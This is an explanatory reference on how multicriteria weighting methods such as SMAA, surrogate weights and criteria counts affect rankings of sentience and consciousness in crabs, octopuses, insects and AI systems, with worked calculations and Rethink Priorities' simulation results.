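Equal weights give the order B, C, A, D. Only 16 per cent of weightings produce that order, and the rest produce five others. The only results that hold under every weighting are that B is in the top two and D is in the bottom two.

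The table can be reduced to a single ranking in several ways, and the result depends on the method. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) describes two. Sorting by average rank puts B first. The "maximum acceptability" ranking, which assigns one candidate to each rank to maximise the sum of the chosen percentages, puts C first and B second. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* uses the Condorcet method, which compares candidates head to head and favours B here.

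Each species' central weight vector represents the weighting held by a typical supporter, someone who would put that species first. With weights in column order, A's vector is (0.66, 0.14, 0.20) and C's is (0.13, 0.46, 0.41). A typical supporter of A therefore gives wound-tending about two thirds of the weight, compared with about an eighth for a typical supporter of C. B's vector is close to equal weights. D has none, because no weighting puts it first.

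When scores are exact, the confidence factors of A, B and C are all 100 per cent, so this measure is useful only when scores are uncertain. Suppose B's score for wound-tending is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. At A's central weights, A would still come first 88 per cent of the time (own calculation). A low confidence factor would mean that even people who share the views most favourable to a species can't be sure the data support putting it first. Tervonen recommends collecting better data in that case.

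Similar candidates also take first-place shares from each other, which Calder lists among the difficulties that Lahdelma and Salminen found in the original method. Suppose a team adds a near-copy of C that scores slightly higher on learning and slightly lower on anatomy. The copy gets about 26 per cent of the first places and C keeps about 21 per cent, so B, still on 28 per cent, now has the most (own calculation). This is a rank reversal on fixed scales, and it affects the tally of first places but not the totals. B's pairwise winning share over C does not change, which is a good reason to publish pairwise shares alongside the table of ranks.

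### Markers that are simply present or absent

Many tables record only whether each species shows each marker. For any two species in such a table, the pairwise winning share has an exact formula, so no simulation is needed.

Suppose A has a markers that B lacks, and B has b markers that A lacks. Markers that both species show add the same amount to both totals, and markers that neither shows add nothing, so only the other a + b markers affect which species ranks higher. A ranks above B when its a markers have more than half of the combined weight of these a + b markers. If all weightings are equally likely, then so are all ways of dividing weight among these markers, and A's share follows a Beta(a, b) distribution.

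The broken stick turns this into a question about coins. Break the stick at a + b − 1 random points and give A the first a pieces from the left. A's portion ends at the a-th break, so it is longer than half the stick whenever fewer than a breaks fall in the left half. Each break has an even chance of falling there. Therefore:

A's winning share = the probability of fewer than a heads in a + b − 1 fair coin tosses

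With three markers against one, A wins unless all three tosses come up heads, which gives 7/8.

| Markers only A has | Markers only B has | A's winning share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 74.6% |
| 11 | 9 | 67.6% |
| 51 | 49 | 58.0% |

*Own calculations.*

A leads by two markers in every row, but the lead becomes less secure as the two species differ on more markers. The 100 per cent in the top row reflects dominance rather than strong evidence, because a single extra marker, however weak, would also produce it, provided B has none that A lacks.

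In tables of this kind, the species with more markers always wins in more than half the weight space, so ranking species by head-to-head majorities gives the same order as counting their markers. The analysis adds a measure of how easily each step in that order could change. The rule does not hold for graded scores. If species A leads species B by 0.5 on one marker and trails by 0.24 on each of two others, A is ahead under equal weights but wins in only 46 per cent of the weight space (own calculation).

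### Why equally likely weightings are not neutral

Drawing all weightings with equal probability treats markers alike, since each of n markers gets an average weight of 1/n, but it gives more weight to categories with more markers. In a table with ten behavioural markers and four anatomical ones, behaviour receives 71 per cent of the weight on average. Anatomy outweighs behaviour in 4.6 per cent of weightings, which by the coin formula is the probability of fewer than four heads in thirteen tosses (own calculation). Sceptics about fish pain who rely on the missing cortex would therefore have almost no influence on the result, merely because the table lists more kinds of behaviour than brain structures.

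Splitting a marker has the same effect. If A's only distinctive marker is wound-tending and B's only distinctive marker is avoidance learning, each ranks higher under half of the possible weightings. If someone then replaces wound-tending with "rubs the wound" and "guards the wound", and A does both, A's share rises to 75 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about A. Splitting wound-tending into three behaviours that A shows would raise its share to 87.5 per cent.

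*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* addresses a related problem, the double counting of information when highly correlated criteria are added up. It replaces the weighted sum with the Choquet integral, a formula that can give overlapping criteria less combined weight than the sum of their separate weights, and it sets the size of this discount from the correlations in the data. This is risky for sentience markers, because two markers that are both good evidence of sentience should tend to occur in the same species, and the discount would penalise them for it. The discount should instead depend on whether the markers still occur together among species that are all sentient, or all not, but no one can sort the species that way in advance.

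Asking people for weights doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In experiments, people gave an objective more total weight when the list divided it into more parts. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, employees of an electricity company weighted the same environmental and economic attributes in a flat list and in a hierarchy. Their answers were consistent with anchoring, in which people start from an initial figure and adjust it too little. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages across large groups, which tend towards even weights, can't establish how individuals behave. That is a fair objection about individual psychology, but it matters less for a team that puts a panel's average weights into its table, because the average would be distorted either way.

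In a large table, random weights also tend to split almost evenly between equal-sized groups of markers. If half of n markers belong to one group, that group holds 50 per cent of the weight on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√(n + 1)). This is 13 percentage points for 14 markers and 3.5 points for 206. With 14 markers, about 6 per cent of draws give a particular half more than 70 per cent of the weight. With 206, fewer than one draw in ten million does so (own calculations). On a large table, the simulation therefore almost never tries a weighting that someone with a strong view about behaviour or anatomy would choose, even though it appears to try every possible one.

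As a result, a long table makes a ranking look more robust than it is. Suppose A has six distinctive markers and B has four, so that A wins under 75 per cent of possible weightings. Splitting every marker into ten gives A sixty and B forty, and raises A's share to 98 per cent (own calculation). Splitting markers can't justify any of that added confidence, though adding new and independent ones could justify some of it.

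### Drawing the weights of groups first

One remedy is to draw weights for the groups, then divide each group's weight among its markers. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) combines SMAA-2 with such a hierarchy, with an overall objective at the top, groups of criteria below it and individual criteria at the bottom.

Suppose a table has six behavioural markers, all found only in A, and four anatomical ones, all found only in B. If all ten weights are drawn together, A wins 75 per cent of the draws. If the weights of the two groups are drawn first, then split among the markers in each group, A wins 50 per cent, and subdividing a behavioural marker no longer changes the result. The balance between behaviour and anatomy also varies widely again, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points regardless of how many markers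 each group contains.

The result still depends on how the team chooses the groups. If it splits behaviour into "care of injuries" and "learning", A is ahead in two groups out of three and its winning share returns to 75 per cent (own calculation). The same problem arises when the groups are theories of consciousness, because an analyst can count two versions of a theory as one group or two. Still, a dispute about how to divide the evidence into three or four broad kinds is easier to follow than the effects of hundreds of decisions about which markers to list.

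### Agreeing on an order of importance

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree that one marker matters more than another. Calder lists five kinds of restriction that SMAA allows: a full or partial order of the weights, a range for each weight, a range for the ratio of two weights, linear inequalities, and non-linear inequalities. Each restriction shrinks the weight space, and the analyst then draws weights uniformly from what is left.

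*Multiple criteria hierarchy process for sorting problems under uncertainty* (2019) describes an easy way to impose an order of importance on the weights. The program draws weights as usual and sorts them, so that the largest goes to the most important criterion and so on. To keep weights within set ranges, it discards any draw that breaks a limit. Discarding would be inefficient for a full order, since only one draw in 720 would satisfy an order of six markers. Van Valkenhoef's *Stochastic Multi-Criteria Acceptability Analysis*, the manual for a free package in the statistics language R, refers users to a companion package that samples directly from a weight space with linear restrictions.

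If everyone agrees that wound-tending in the worked table deserves at least as much weight as learning, and learning at least as much as anatomy, A comes first in 64 per cent of the remaining weightings and B in 36 per cent. C, which came first most often before this restriction, can't come first. If everyone agrees on the opposite order, C comes first in 95 per cent (own calculations). An agreed order can therefore settle a ranking, but in sentience research people often dispute the order.

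A published drug assessment shows a milder effect. IMI PROTECT's *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)* compared three weight-loss drugs and a placebo on five criteria, using 100,000 draws. Sibutramine came first in 74 per cent of draws with no information about the weights, in 82 per cent with either ranges or an order of importance, and in 83 per cent with fixed weights. It still lost in 17 per cent of draws with fixed weights, so uncertainty in the clinical data must have mattered more than uncertainty about the weights.

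However, the four sets of weights were not all consistent with each other. Gastrointestinal disorders came last in the order of importance and had a range of 0 to 0.4, yet their fixed weight was 0.6, the second highest. The stable result suggests that sibutramine's lead didn't depend much on this criterion. If the scores had been closer, the inconsistency could have changed the winner.

In Calder's simulations, a small amount of information about preferences was enough to approximate a full model's rankings fairly well, but avoiding errors in the inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Putting the markers in the wrong order of importance is one such error, and the narrower set of results it produces would look precise despite the mistake.

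### Turning an order into a single set of weights

An analyst can also skip the simulation and convert the order directly into "surrogate" weights. The best-known formula is the rank-order centroid. The marker in position i out of n receives

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

For three markers, the weights are (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.61, (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.28 and (1/3)/3 = 0.11. These are the averages of all the weightings that fit the markers' order of importance. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, notes that the formula tends to favour the top criterion and describes several alternatives. The example below applies two of them to the worked table, with wound-tending as the most important marker and anatomy as the least.

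| Formula | Weight of marker i is proportional to | Weights for three markers | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 1/i + … + 1/n | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | A |
| Sum reciprocal | 1/i + (n + 1 − i)/n | 0.52, 0.30, 0.17 | A and B tie |
| Rank sum | n + 1 − i | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | B |

*Own calculations on the constructed example; weights rounded.*

The three formulas start from the same agreed order but produce three different results. A leads in about two thirds of the weightings that fit this order and B leads in the rest, but none of the formulas shows this split.

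The centroid long seemed the best choice. Barron and Barrett's *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996) found it more accurate than the other formulas they tested at identifying the best option. Tests of this kind draw random "true" weights, keep only their order, and check how often the surrogate weights pick the same best option. Kunsch and Ishizaka's *A note on using centroid weights in additive multi-criteria decision analysis* (2019) showed that the centroid performs best only if the true weights are drawn in a way that imitates people dividing a fixed number of points among the criteria.

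Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, compared two ways of drawing random weights. When they drew uniformly from the weight space, the largest, middle and smallest of three weights averaged 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, exactly the centroid weights. When they drew three separate numbers and divided each by the sum, the averages were 0.52, 0.32 and 0.15. In one set of simulations with twelve criteria and twelve options, switching from the first method to the second cut the centroid formula's success rate from 83 to 73 per cent and raised rank sum's from 73 to 88 per cent. The sum reciprocal formula stayed at 80 to 81 per cent. With three criteria and three options, all the formulas succeeded in about nine cases out of ten, so the choice of formula matters mostly for longer lists.

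Evidence from real decisions also counts against the centroid. Burk and Nehring (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, compared eight methods with a large sample of weights that people had given. The sum reciprocal formula came closest to these weights on average, and the centroid did relatively poorly. An analyst who needs one set of weights from an agreed order therefore has some reason to prefer sum reciprocal. But those weights expressed preferences, and nobody has a sample of correct weights for markers of sentience to test a formula against.

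### Why 80 per cent acceptability is not an 80 per cent probability

When a species ranks first in 80 per cent of draws, that figure can be read as its chance of being the most likely to be sentient only if the draws match what someone reasonably believes about the weights. Usually they don't. The analyst draws uniformly because nobody has supplied anything better, and Arcidiacono and colleagues stress that the usual assumption of equal probability for all sampled weightings "is not necessarily true".

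In the two-marker table at the start of this reference, species A beats species B whenever behaviour has a weight above 3/7, so A's winning share under uniform draws is 4/7, or 57 per cent. With the same scores, someone who is 80 per cent sure that behaviour deserves less than 3/7 of the weight should give A's lead only a 20 per cent chance of being correct.

Arcidiacono and colleagues propose learning those beliefs from comparisons that people find easy. Their method finds a weighting that fits the comparisons and assigns lower probability to weightings further from it. Animal researchers could supply comparisons between well-studied species and use the resulting distribution to rank little-studied ones. This risks circularity, because if the researchers judged the familiar animals partly by their resemblance to humans, the weights would carry that judgement over to the unfamiliar ones.

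Even a well-founded distribution of weights would leave the choice of markers untested, so a list biased towards social animals would distort every draw. Running ten million draws would estimate A's 57 per cent very precisely but add no evidence about either animal.

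## Counting fulfilled criteria in crabs, octopuses, insects and AI systems

In some of the most influential assessments of animal sentience, researchers list criteria and count how many each animal meets, without setting weights. This count is equivalent to a weighted sum in which each of n criteria has a weight of 1/n, so the same tests apply to the resulting ranking.

### Eight criteria for crabs and octopuses

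In 2020 the British government asked a team at the London School of Economics whether animal welfare law should cover cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps). Birch, Browning and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies and assessed the animals on eight criteria:

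1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. Its brain has regions that integrate information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or similar substances in its own body change how it responds to harmful stimuli.
5. It trades off avoiding harm against gaining a reward.
6. It protects injuries flexibly, for example by tending the injured spot.
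7. It learns to associate harm with other stimuli, or learns new ways to avoid it.
8. When injured, it values a painkiller or anaesthetic, for example by coming to prefer the place where it received one.

The list leaves out trying to escape from injury because an animal might do this by reflex without feeling pain, as a member of the team explains in an article for LSE (2023).

The team rated its confidence that each kind of animal meets each criterion. Very high confidence means the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and very low confidence means there is hardly any good evidence either way. Only criteria with high or very high confidence count towards the total. Seven or eight count as "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six as "strong" evidence, three or four as "substantial" evidence, and two as "some" evidence. With one or none, sentience is unknown, or unlikely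 if good studies show that the animals fail the other criteria.

The confidence cut-off affects the totals. Octopuses score seven because the team had only medium confidence that they make the trade-offs in criterion 5. If medium confidence were enough, octopuses would score eight.

*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the same framework to six orders of insects, keeping it almost unchanged so that readers could compare the results with those for crabs and octopuses. The insect totals in the table come from *Insects may feel pain, says growing evidence* (Gibbons, Crump and Chittka, 2022). The cephalopod totals come from Schnell and colleagues and the decapod totals from *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, two papers based on the earlier review.

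| Group | Criteria met (of 8) | Evidence of sentience or pain |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| Flies and mosquitoes | 6 | Strong |
| Cockroaches and termites | 6 | Strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish and squid | 4 | Substantial |
| Bees, wasps and ants | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
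| Butterflies and moths | 3 | Substantial |
| Crickets and grasshoppers | 3 | Substantial |
| Beetles | 2 | Some |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |

*Insect totals are for adults.*

Flies rank above true crabs, although the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which followed the London School of Economics report, covers crabs and not insects. The ranking is also easy to misread. The insect review's tables grade the evidence that each kind of insect feels any pain, but one reader of an online summary first thought they showed how much pain each kind feels.

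### Dropping or doubling a criterion

If an animal meets one of the eight criteria, removing that criterion lowers the animal's total by one, and doubling the criterion's weight raises it by one. Neither change affects the total of an animal that doesn't meet the criterion. The totals alone are therefore enough to tell which grades could change.

| Criteria met | Grade | Criteria whose removal lowers the grade | Criteria whose doubling raises the grade |
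|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Very strong | 7 of 8 | None |
| 6 | Strong | None | 6 of 8 |
| 5 | Strong | 5 of 8 | None |
| 4 | Substantial | None | 4 of 8 |
| 3 | Substantial | 3 of 8 | None |
| 2 | Some | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| 1 | Unknown | None | 1 of 8 |

*Own calculations, with the thresholds unchanged.*

Dropping any one of the five criteria that true crabs meet would lower their grade from "strong" to "substantial", but flies would keep their grade whichever criterion was dropped. Doubling the weight of any one of the four criteria that cuttlefish meet would raise their grade to "strong".

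If the thresholds change in proportion to the length of the list, removing a criterion gives the same results as with fixed thresholds, but doubling one can no longer raise a grade and can lower it. For example, doubling a criterion that true crabs do not meet leaves them with 5 points out of 9, below the new threshold of 5.6 for "strong" (own calculation).

The order of the groups is more stable than their grades. Dropping or doubling one criterion changes the gap between two totals by at most one, so it can produce a tie but cannot reverse an order. Putting true crabs above flies by changing a single weight would require a criterion that crabs meet and flies do not, with more than twice the normal weight, or over 22 per cent of the total. In general, if one animal leads another by d criteria, they tie when a criterion that only the second animal meets has d + 1 times the normal weight (own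 calculation).

### What the totals reveal about other weightings

The totals also limit the pairwise winning share. Flies lack two criteria, so true crabs can meet at most two that flies do not. If crabs meet both, flies must meet three that crabs lack, and by the coin-toss rule for yes-or-no markers, flies rank higher under 69 per cent of weightings. If crabs meet neither, flies dominate them.

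| Pair | Totals | Lowest possible share for the leader | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses and cuttlefish | 7 and 4 | 94% | 100% |
| Flies and beetles | 6 and 2 | 94% | 100% |
| Octopuses and true crabs | 7 and 5 | 88% | 100% |
| True crabs and lobsters | 5 and 3 | 77% | 100% |
| Flies and true crabs | 6 and 5 | 69% | 100% |
| Bees and crickets | 4 and 3 | 66% | 100% |

*Own calculations, with all weightings of the eight criteria equally likely.*

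True crabs meet criteria 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Octopuses meet all of these as well as 3 and 8, so no weighting can put true crabs ahead. New evidence could still weaken this result. If an experiment convinced the team that crabs make the trade-offs in criterion 5, the share of weightings that put octopuses ahead would fall from 100 to 75 per cent (own calculation).

Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, justify the count by arguing that each criterion adds to the case for pain. That is plausible, but it supports only a partial ranking. It implies that octopuses have a stronger case than true crabs, because they meet every criterion that true crabs meet and more. Ranking an animal that meets criteria 1, 2, 3 and 4 above one that meets 5, 6 and 7 would also require the criteria to carry similar weight.

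There are reasons to doubt that the criteria deserve equal weight. Criterion 3 requires pathways connecting nociceptors (criterion 1) to integrative brain regions (criterion 2), so an animal cannot meet it without meeting the other two. One well-established anatomical finding can therefore add three points, while evidence that an injured animal seeks out a painkiller adds one.

How strongly one criterion supports sentience also depends on which others are met. *Animal Consciousness: The Interplay of Neural and Behavioural Evidence* (Crump and Birch, 2022) discusses an experiment in which crows' brain activity differed according to whether the birds reported seeing a stimulus. Linking that activity to consciousness requires assuming that the trained response reports experience. Interpreting neural findings thus depends on behavioural ones, and the two together make a stronger case than either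 alone. A count does not reflect this, because it gives three points both to an animal that meets only the three anatomical criteria and to one that meets a mixture of anatomical and behavioural criteria.

### How unstudied traits lower a rank

None of the low totals shows that an animal fails a criterion. Schnell and colleagues write that unmet criteria in cephalopods "invariably reflected a lack of positive evidence", and that they were not confident in any case that a group failed one. They describe sentience in nautiluses as unknown because there is little research on the group. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*, by members of the same team, makes the same point about decapods and adds that scientists have barely studied shrimps. The insect review found no good evidence that any insect fails a criterion, and Gibbons and colleagues note that there are few relevant studies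 of beetles.

Octopuses meet all seven of the criteria that researchers have settled for them with high confidence, and nautiluses meet the only one settled for them. If groups were ranked by the proportion of settled criteria they meet, every group in the table would tie. Their totals differ only because researchers have confirmed more criteria for some groups than for others.

The totals don't necessarily reflect research effort alone. Scientists may have kept studying octopuses because early experiments gave promising results. The absence of confirmed failures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because negative results are less likely to be published and it is harder to show convincingly that an animal lacks a capacity than that it has one. But a total of three doesn't show how much of the shortfall is due to the animal.

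Whether a criterion is unstudied or failed can greatly change the estimated probability of sentience. Suppose reviewers start from a probability of 10 per cent, and every confirmed criterion doubles the odds that an animal is sentient, every confirmed failure halves them, and an unstudied criterion leaves them unchanged. An animal that meets three criteria and has no data on the other five reaches 47 per cent, while one that meets three and fails five falls to about 3 per cent (own calculation). Both would receive the grade "substantial" because both meet three criteria. The official grades separate unstudied from absent traits only for animals that meet at most one criterion.

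In the same model, a count gives the right order only if reviewers start with the same probability of sentience for every animal. If they start at 10 per cent for crabs and 1 per cent for flies, meeting five criteria raises the probability for crabs to 78 per cent, while meeting six raises it for flies to only 39 per cent (own calculation). Reviewers would need to justify those starting points, and the impression that flies are less like us would not be an adequate reason.

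Filling the gaps with a single guess does not correct for research effort. If an animal meets k criteria and each of the others has the same probability p of turning out to be met, its expected total is

k + p(8 − k) = 8p + (1 − p)k

The order is the same for every value of p below 1, though the gaps shrink as p rises. The order can change if p differs between animals. If flies have an even chance of fulfilling each of their two remaining criteria, their expected total is 7. Bees would overtake them if the probability for each of their four remaining criteria exceeded 75 per cent (own calculation). That seems possible, since fruit flies, a standard laboratory animal, have had far more attention from neuroscientists than most insects. Rethink Priorities also had to decide how to treat unknown traits when it compared eighteen kinds of animal.

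Pooling species can also raise a total. If one species of fly supplies the evidence for learning and another the evidence for wound-tending, the order Diptera gets credit for both, even though researchers may not have shown both in either species. Large, well-studied groups have more chances to gain points this way. Totals also vary with age within a group. Young cockroaches and flies, and caterpillars in their last stage, meet only three or four criteria. Researchers have run fewer of the relevant experiments on juveniles, so the difference between larvae and adults may partly reflect missing data.

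The London School of Economics team recommended treating all cephalopods and decapods as sentient, regardless of how many criteria each group fulfilled, and advised against protecting only octopuses or true crabs. If a government had instead required at least five criteria for protection, it would have excluded lobsters, squid and shrimps, at least some of them because too few experiments had been done on them.

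### Fourteen indicators from several theories

The criteria for crabs and insects concern pain, while lists for AI systems usually concern consciousness in general. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (2019) looked for criteria that could cover both animals and machines. The most widely used list is now the fourteen indicators that Butlin, Long and colleagues proposed in 2023 and revised in 2025.

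| Source of the indicators | What it says consciousness involves | Indicators | Share of a simple count | Share if all six sources are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | Making information available throughout the system | 4 | 29% | 17% |
| Higher-order theories | Monitoring one's own mental states | 4 | 29% | 17% |
| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback within perception | 2 | 14% | 17% |
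| Agency and embodiment | Pursuing goals and modelling one's effects on the world | 2 | 14% | 17% |
| Attention schema theory | A model of one's own attention | 1 | 7% | 17% |
| Predictive processing | Predicting sensory input and correcting the errors | 1 | 7% | 17% |

*Indicators from the 2023 list; shares are own calculations.*

Counting gives global workspace theory four times the weight of attention schema theory, only because its description has more parts. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) reports that Michael Graziano, who developed attention schema theory, calls it "a foundation for engineering artificial consciousness". Someone who accepts attention schema theory would put most of the weight on its indicator, which gets a fourteenth of the weight in a count.

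The theories also differ on whether strengths in one area can make up for gaps in another. Hakwan Lau, who defends a higher-order theory, thinks consciousness requires a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. On that view, a system that had the other thirteen indicators but lacked this one would not be conscious, yet counting indicators would rank it near the top.

Three hypothetical AI systems show how much the order can depend on these choices. System X has all four global workspace indicators. System Y has the attention schema and predictive processing indicators and one of the two recurrent processing indicators. System Z has three of the four global workspace indicators and three of the four higher-order indicators.

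| System | Indicators met | Average over the six sources | Sources fully satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 0.42 | 2 |
| Z | 6 | 0.25 | 0 |

*Constructed example; own calculations.*

Z ranks first and Y last by number of indicators. Averaging over the six sources puts Y first and X last, and counting only the sources that a system satisfies in full puts Y first and Z last. Random weights also give conflicting results. X scores above Y in 66 per cent of draws when the analyst draws all fourteen weights together, but in only 17 per cent when the analyst first draws a weight for each source and then splits it equally among that source's indicators (own calculation).

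Weighting the six sources equally would still not treat the theories quite evenly, because some indicators matter to more than one theory. According to ANU's *Are animals and AI conscious?*, which shares an author with the revised list, some indicators are shared by many theories, and most of the others are required by only one theory but still count as evidence under others. It gives informational feedback as an example. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* also discusses how several of the theories depend on some form of feedback.

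Suppose six sources have equal weight and a feedback indicator gets half the weight of recurrent processing theory, or 8 per cent of the total. If global workspace theory and predictive processing each gave it a fifth of their weight as well, its share would rise to 15 per cent (own calculation). To set these weights, an analyst would have to ask supporters of each theory how much an indicator matters to them, rather than assign it only to the theory that first supplied it.

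### Whether the list's creators endorse counting

Butlin, Long and colleagues regard a system with more of the indicators as a better candidate for consciousness, but they set no thresholds like those in the animal studies. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, the revised version, says that the indicators can "inform credences", meaning degrees of belief. How much an indicator should change someone's belief then depends on how likely that person thinks the theory behind it is. In the 2023 report, Butlin, Long and colleagues also call their list provisional and expect it to change, so a system's total could rise or fall even if the system stays the same.

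The 2023 report found no AI system with more than a few of the indicators and concluded that none appeared to be a strong candidate for consciousness. It also argued that developers could probably implement most of the indicators individually with existing techniques. ANU states the verdict much more firmly: "No existing AI system (including ChatGPT) is conscious." A low count justifies that statement only if the theories are right and the missing indicators are really absent.

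For AI systems, as for beetles, some indicators that seem to be missing may just have been hard to detect. In 2023 reviewers judged the global workspace indicators from a system's architecture alone. In 2026 Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal representations of a trained language model and found a set that they interpret as working like a global workspace. Researchers at Eleos AI, which studies AI welfare, were more cautious about that interpretation but agreed that the work was important. Whether or not the interpretation is right, further research can change which indicators a model appears to meet.

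### Scoring animals and AI systems on the same list

Cameron Berg of Reciprocal Research and Patrick Butlin have since applied the indicators to animals as well as AI systems. *The Economist* reported in August 2026 that octopuses met fewer indicators than humans, mice, crows or chickens, but more than any AI system. The study was still forthcoming then, and Berg and Butlin had not released the table of scores behind this ranking.

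In this method, several leading AI models score each system from one to ten on every indicator, instead of counting the criteria it fulfills. They work from descriptions that hide the system's identity. Humans come first, followed by other animals, and a thermostat comes last with a score near zero. When the six theories have similar weight, no AI system scores above any animal in the study, although an AI coding agent similar to Claude Code scores only a little below fish and bees. The scores estimate how likely a system is to have the properties that the theories describe, not how likely it is to be conscious.

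Giving the theories similar weight prevents those that supply more indicators from having more influence on the total. But the gap between the agent and the bee is small enough that different theory weights might reverse their order, and testing this requires the scores under each theory. If the agent scores higher than the bee under even one theory, giving that theory enough weight will put the agent ahead.

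In the talk abstract *Measuring Machine Consciousness*, Berg reports "high rank-ordering stability across evaluation conditions". This suggests that the evaluators are reliable, provided they do not all share the same mistakes. It is weaker evidence about the order of close pairs. In a list of twenty systems, swapping two neighbours leaves a rank correlation above 0.998, where 1 means identical orders (own calculation), so a list could be very stable overall while the agent and the bee changed places from one condition to the next.

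Gaps in knowledge may also affect the rows unevenly. Most of the indicators concern how a system processes information, and neuroscientists have studied mouse brains much more than octopus brains, so the octopus might rank below the mouse partly because data are missing. By contrast, developers can inspect every part of an AI system, though they cannot always tell what training has produced inside it. If evaluators give low scores both when they know an indicator is absent and when they are unsure, the ranking of the octopus and the mouse will have the same flaw as that of the nautilus and the cuttlefish.

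Putting animals and machines in one table also assumes that an indicator means the same thing in both. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) describes this as part of what Browning and Veit call the extrapolation problem, which is that applying an indicator validated on humans to anything else requires further assumptions. Similar bodies, similar functions and shared ancestry support those assumptions for animals. But according to Koch, whom the paper cites, researchers carry over an indicator's weight from biological cases to AI systems without independent support.

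A table with one weight per column cannot represent this objection, because the weight would have to differ between rows. Discounting every indicator for AI systems would lower the coding agent's score and leave the bee's unchanged. The bee would stay ahead, as in the published order, but by a wider margin, which would undermine the claim that the agent comes close.

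## Rethink Priorities' simulation of sentience in eighteen animals

For a project by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Duffy estimated the probability of sentience, which a count of criteria doesn't provide, for eighteen kinds of animal, from pigs to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Each estimate starts from a prior, the probability assigned before considering the marker evidence, and moves up or down according to how many markers the animal shows. The ranges from 10,000 draws per animal are wide (0.038 to 0.905 for bees), but they reflect only uncertainty about the priors and about which markers each animal shows, because the weights are the same in every run.

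### How one draw works

Reviewers went through the scientific literature and judged whether each animal shows each marker. The program turns their verbal judgements into probabilities.

| Judgement | Range of probabilities | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Likely yes | 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 |
| Lean yes | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Lean no | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Likely no | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

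*Ranges from Duffy; midpoints are own calculations.*

A single draw for one animal then runs as follows.

1. For each marker, pick a probability at random from the range, and use it to decide whether the marker is present (1) or absent (0).
2. Add up the results, counting markers that the team is confident matter for sentience five times as much as the others. Call the total S.
3. Do the same for the markers that unconscious processes in humans sometimes show. Call this total U.
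4. Draw a prior for the animal.
5. Calculate the updated probability:

P = prior × (S / U)^(1/4)

Step 3 accounts for the fact that some impressive behaviour doesn't require consciousness. If classical conditioning can happen unconsciously in people, finding it in a fly is little reason to think the fly is conscious. An animal that scores the same as unconscious human processes keeps its prior probability of sentience, while a higher score raises that probability and a lower score reduces it.

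An animal's score changes its prior only slightly. An animal with a prior of 0.40 that scores 12, against 8 for unconscious human processes, gets a probability of 0.40 × 1.5^(1/4), or 0.44. Its score would need to be sixteen times that of unconscious human processes to double the prior (own calculations).

Bayes' theorem inspired the formula, though Duffy says the analogy is "not watertight". One difference is that Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of sentience, while this formula multiplies the probability. The published tables show this for ants, whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles after the update are 0.89, 0.91 and 0.92 times those of the prior. Multiplying the odds by 0.9 would have given a 95th percentile of about 0.61, rather than the published 0.58 (own calculations). Multiplying a probability can also give a result above 1. The program seems to cap results at 0.99, which presumably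 explains why pigs, cows, chickens and octopuses all have exactly that value as their 95th percentile.

### The results

Duffy repeated the procedure with five different sets of markers and chose the set containing only high-confidence markers for the main results.

| Animal | Mean prior | Mean result | Median result | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.850 | 0.925 | 0.973 | 0.737–0.990 |
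| Cows | 0.850 | 0.910 | 0.945 | 0.712–0.990 |
| Chickens | 0.817 | 0.876 | 0.904 | 0.629–0.990 |
| Octopuses | 0.749 | 0.783 | 0.775 | 0.439–0.990 |
| Bees | 0.450 | 0.466 | 0.422 | 0.038–0.905 |
| Carp | 0.432 | 0.453 | 0.328 | 0.081–0.912 |
| Crayfish | 0.434 | 0.453 | 0.327 | 0.082–0.910 |
| Fruit flies | 0.425 | 0.451 | 0.329 | 0.067–0.919 |
| Salmon | 0.433 | 0.451 | 0.327 | 0.078–0.909 |
| Crabs | 0.434 | 0.426 | 0.308 | 0.078–0.850 |
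| Ants | 0.334 | 0.300 | 0.234 | 0.032–0.580 |
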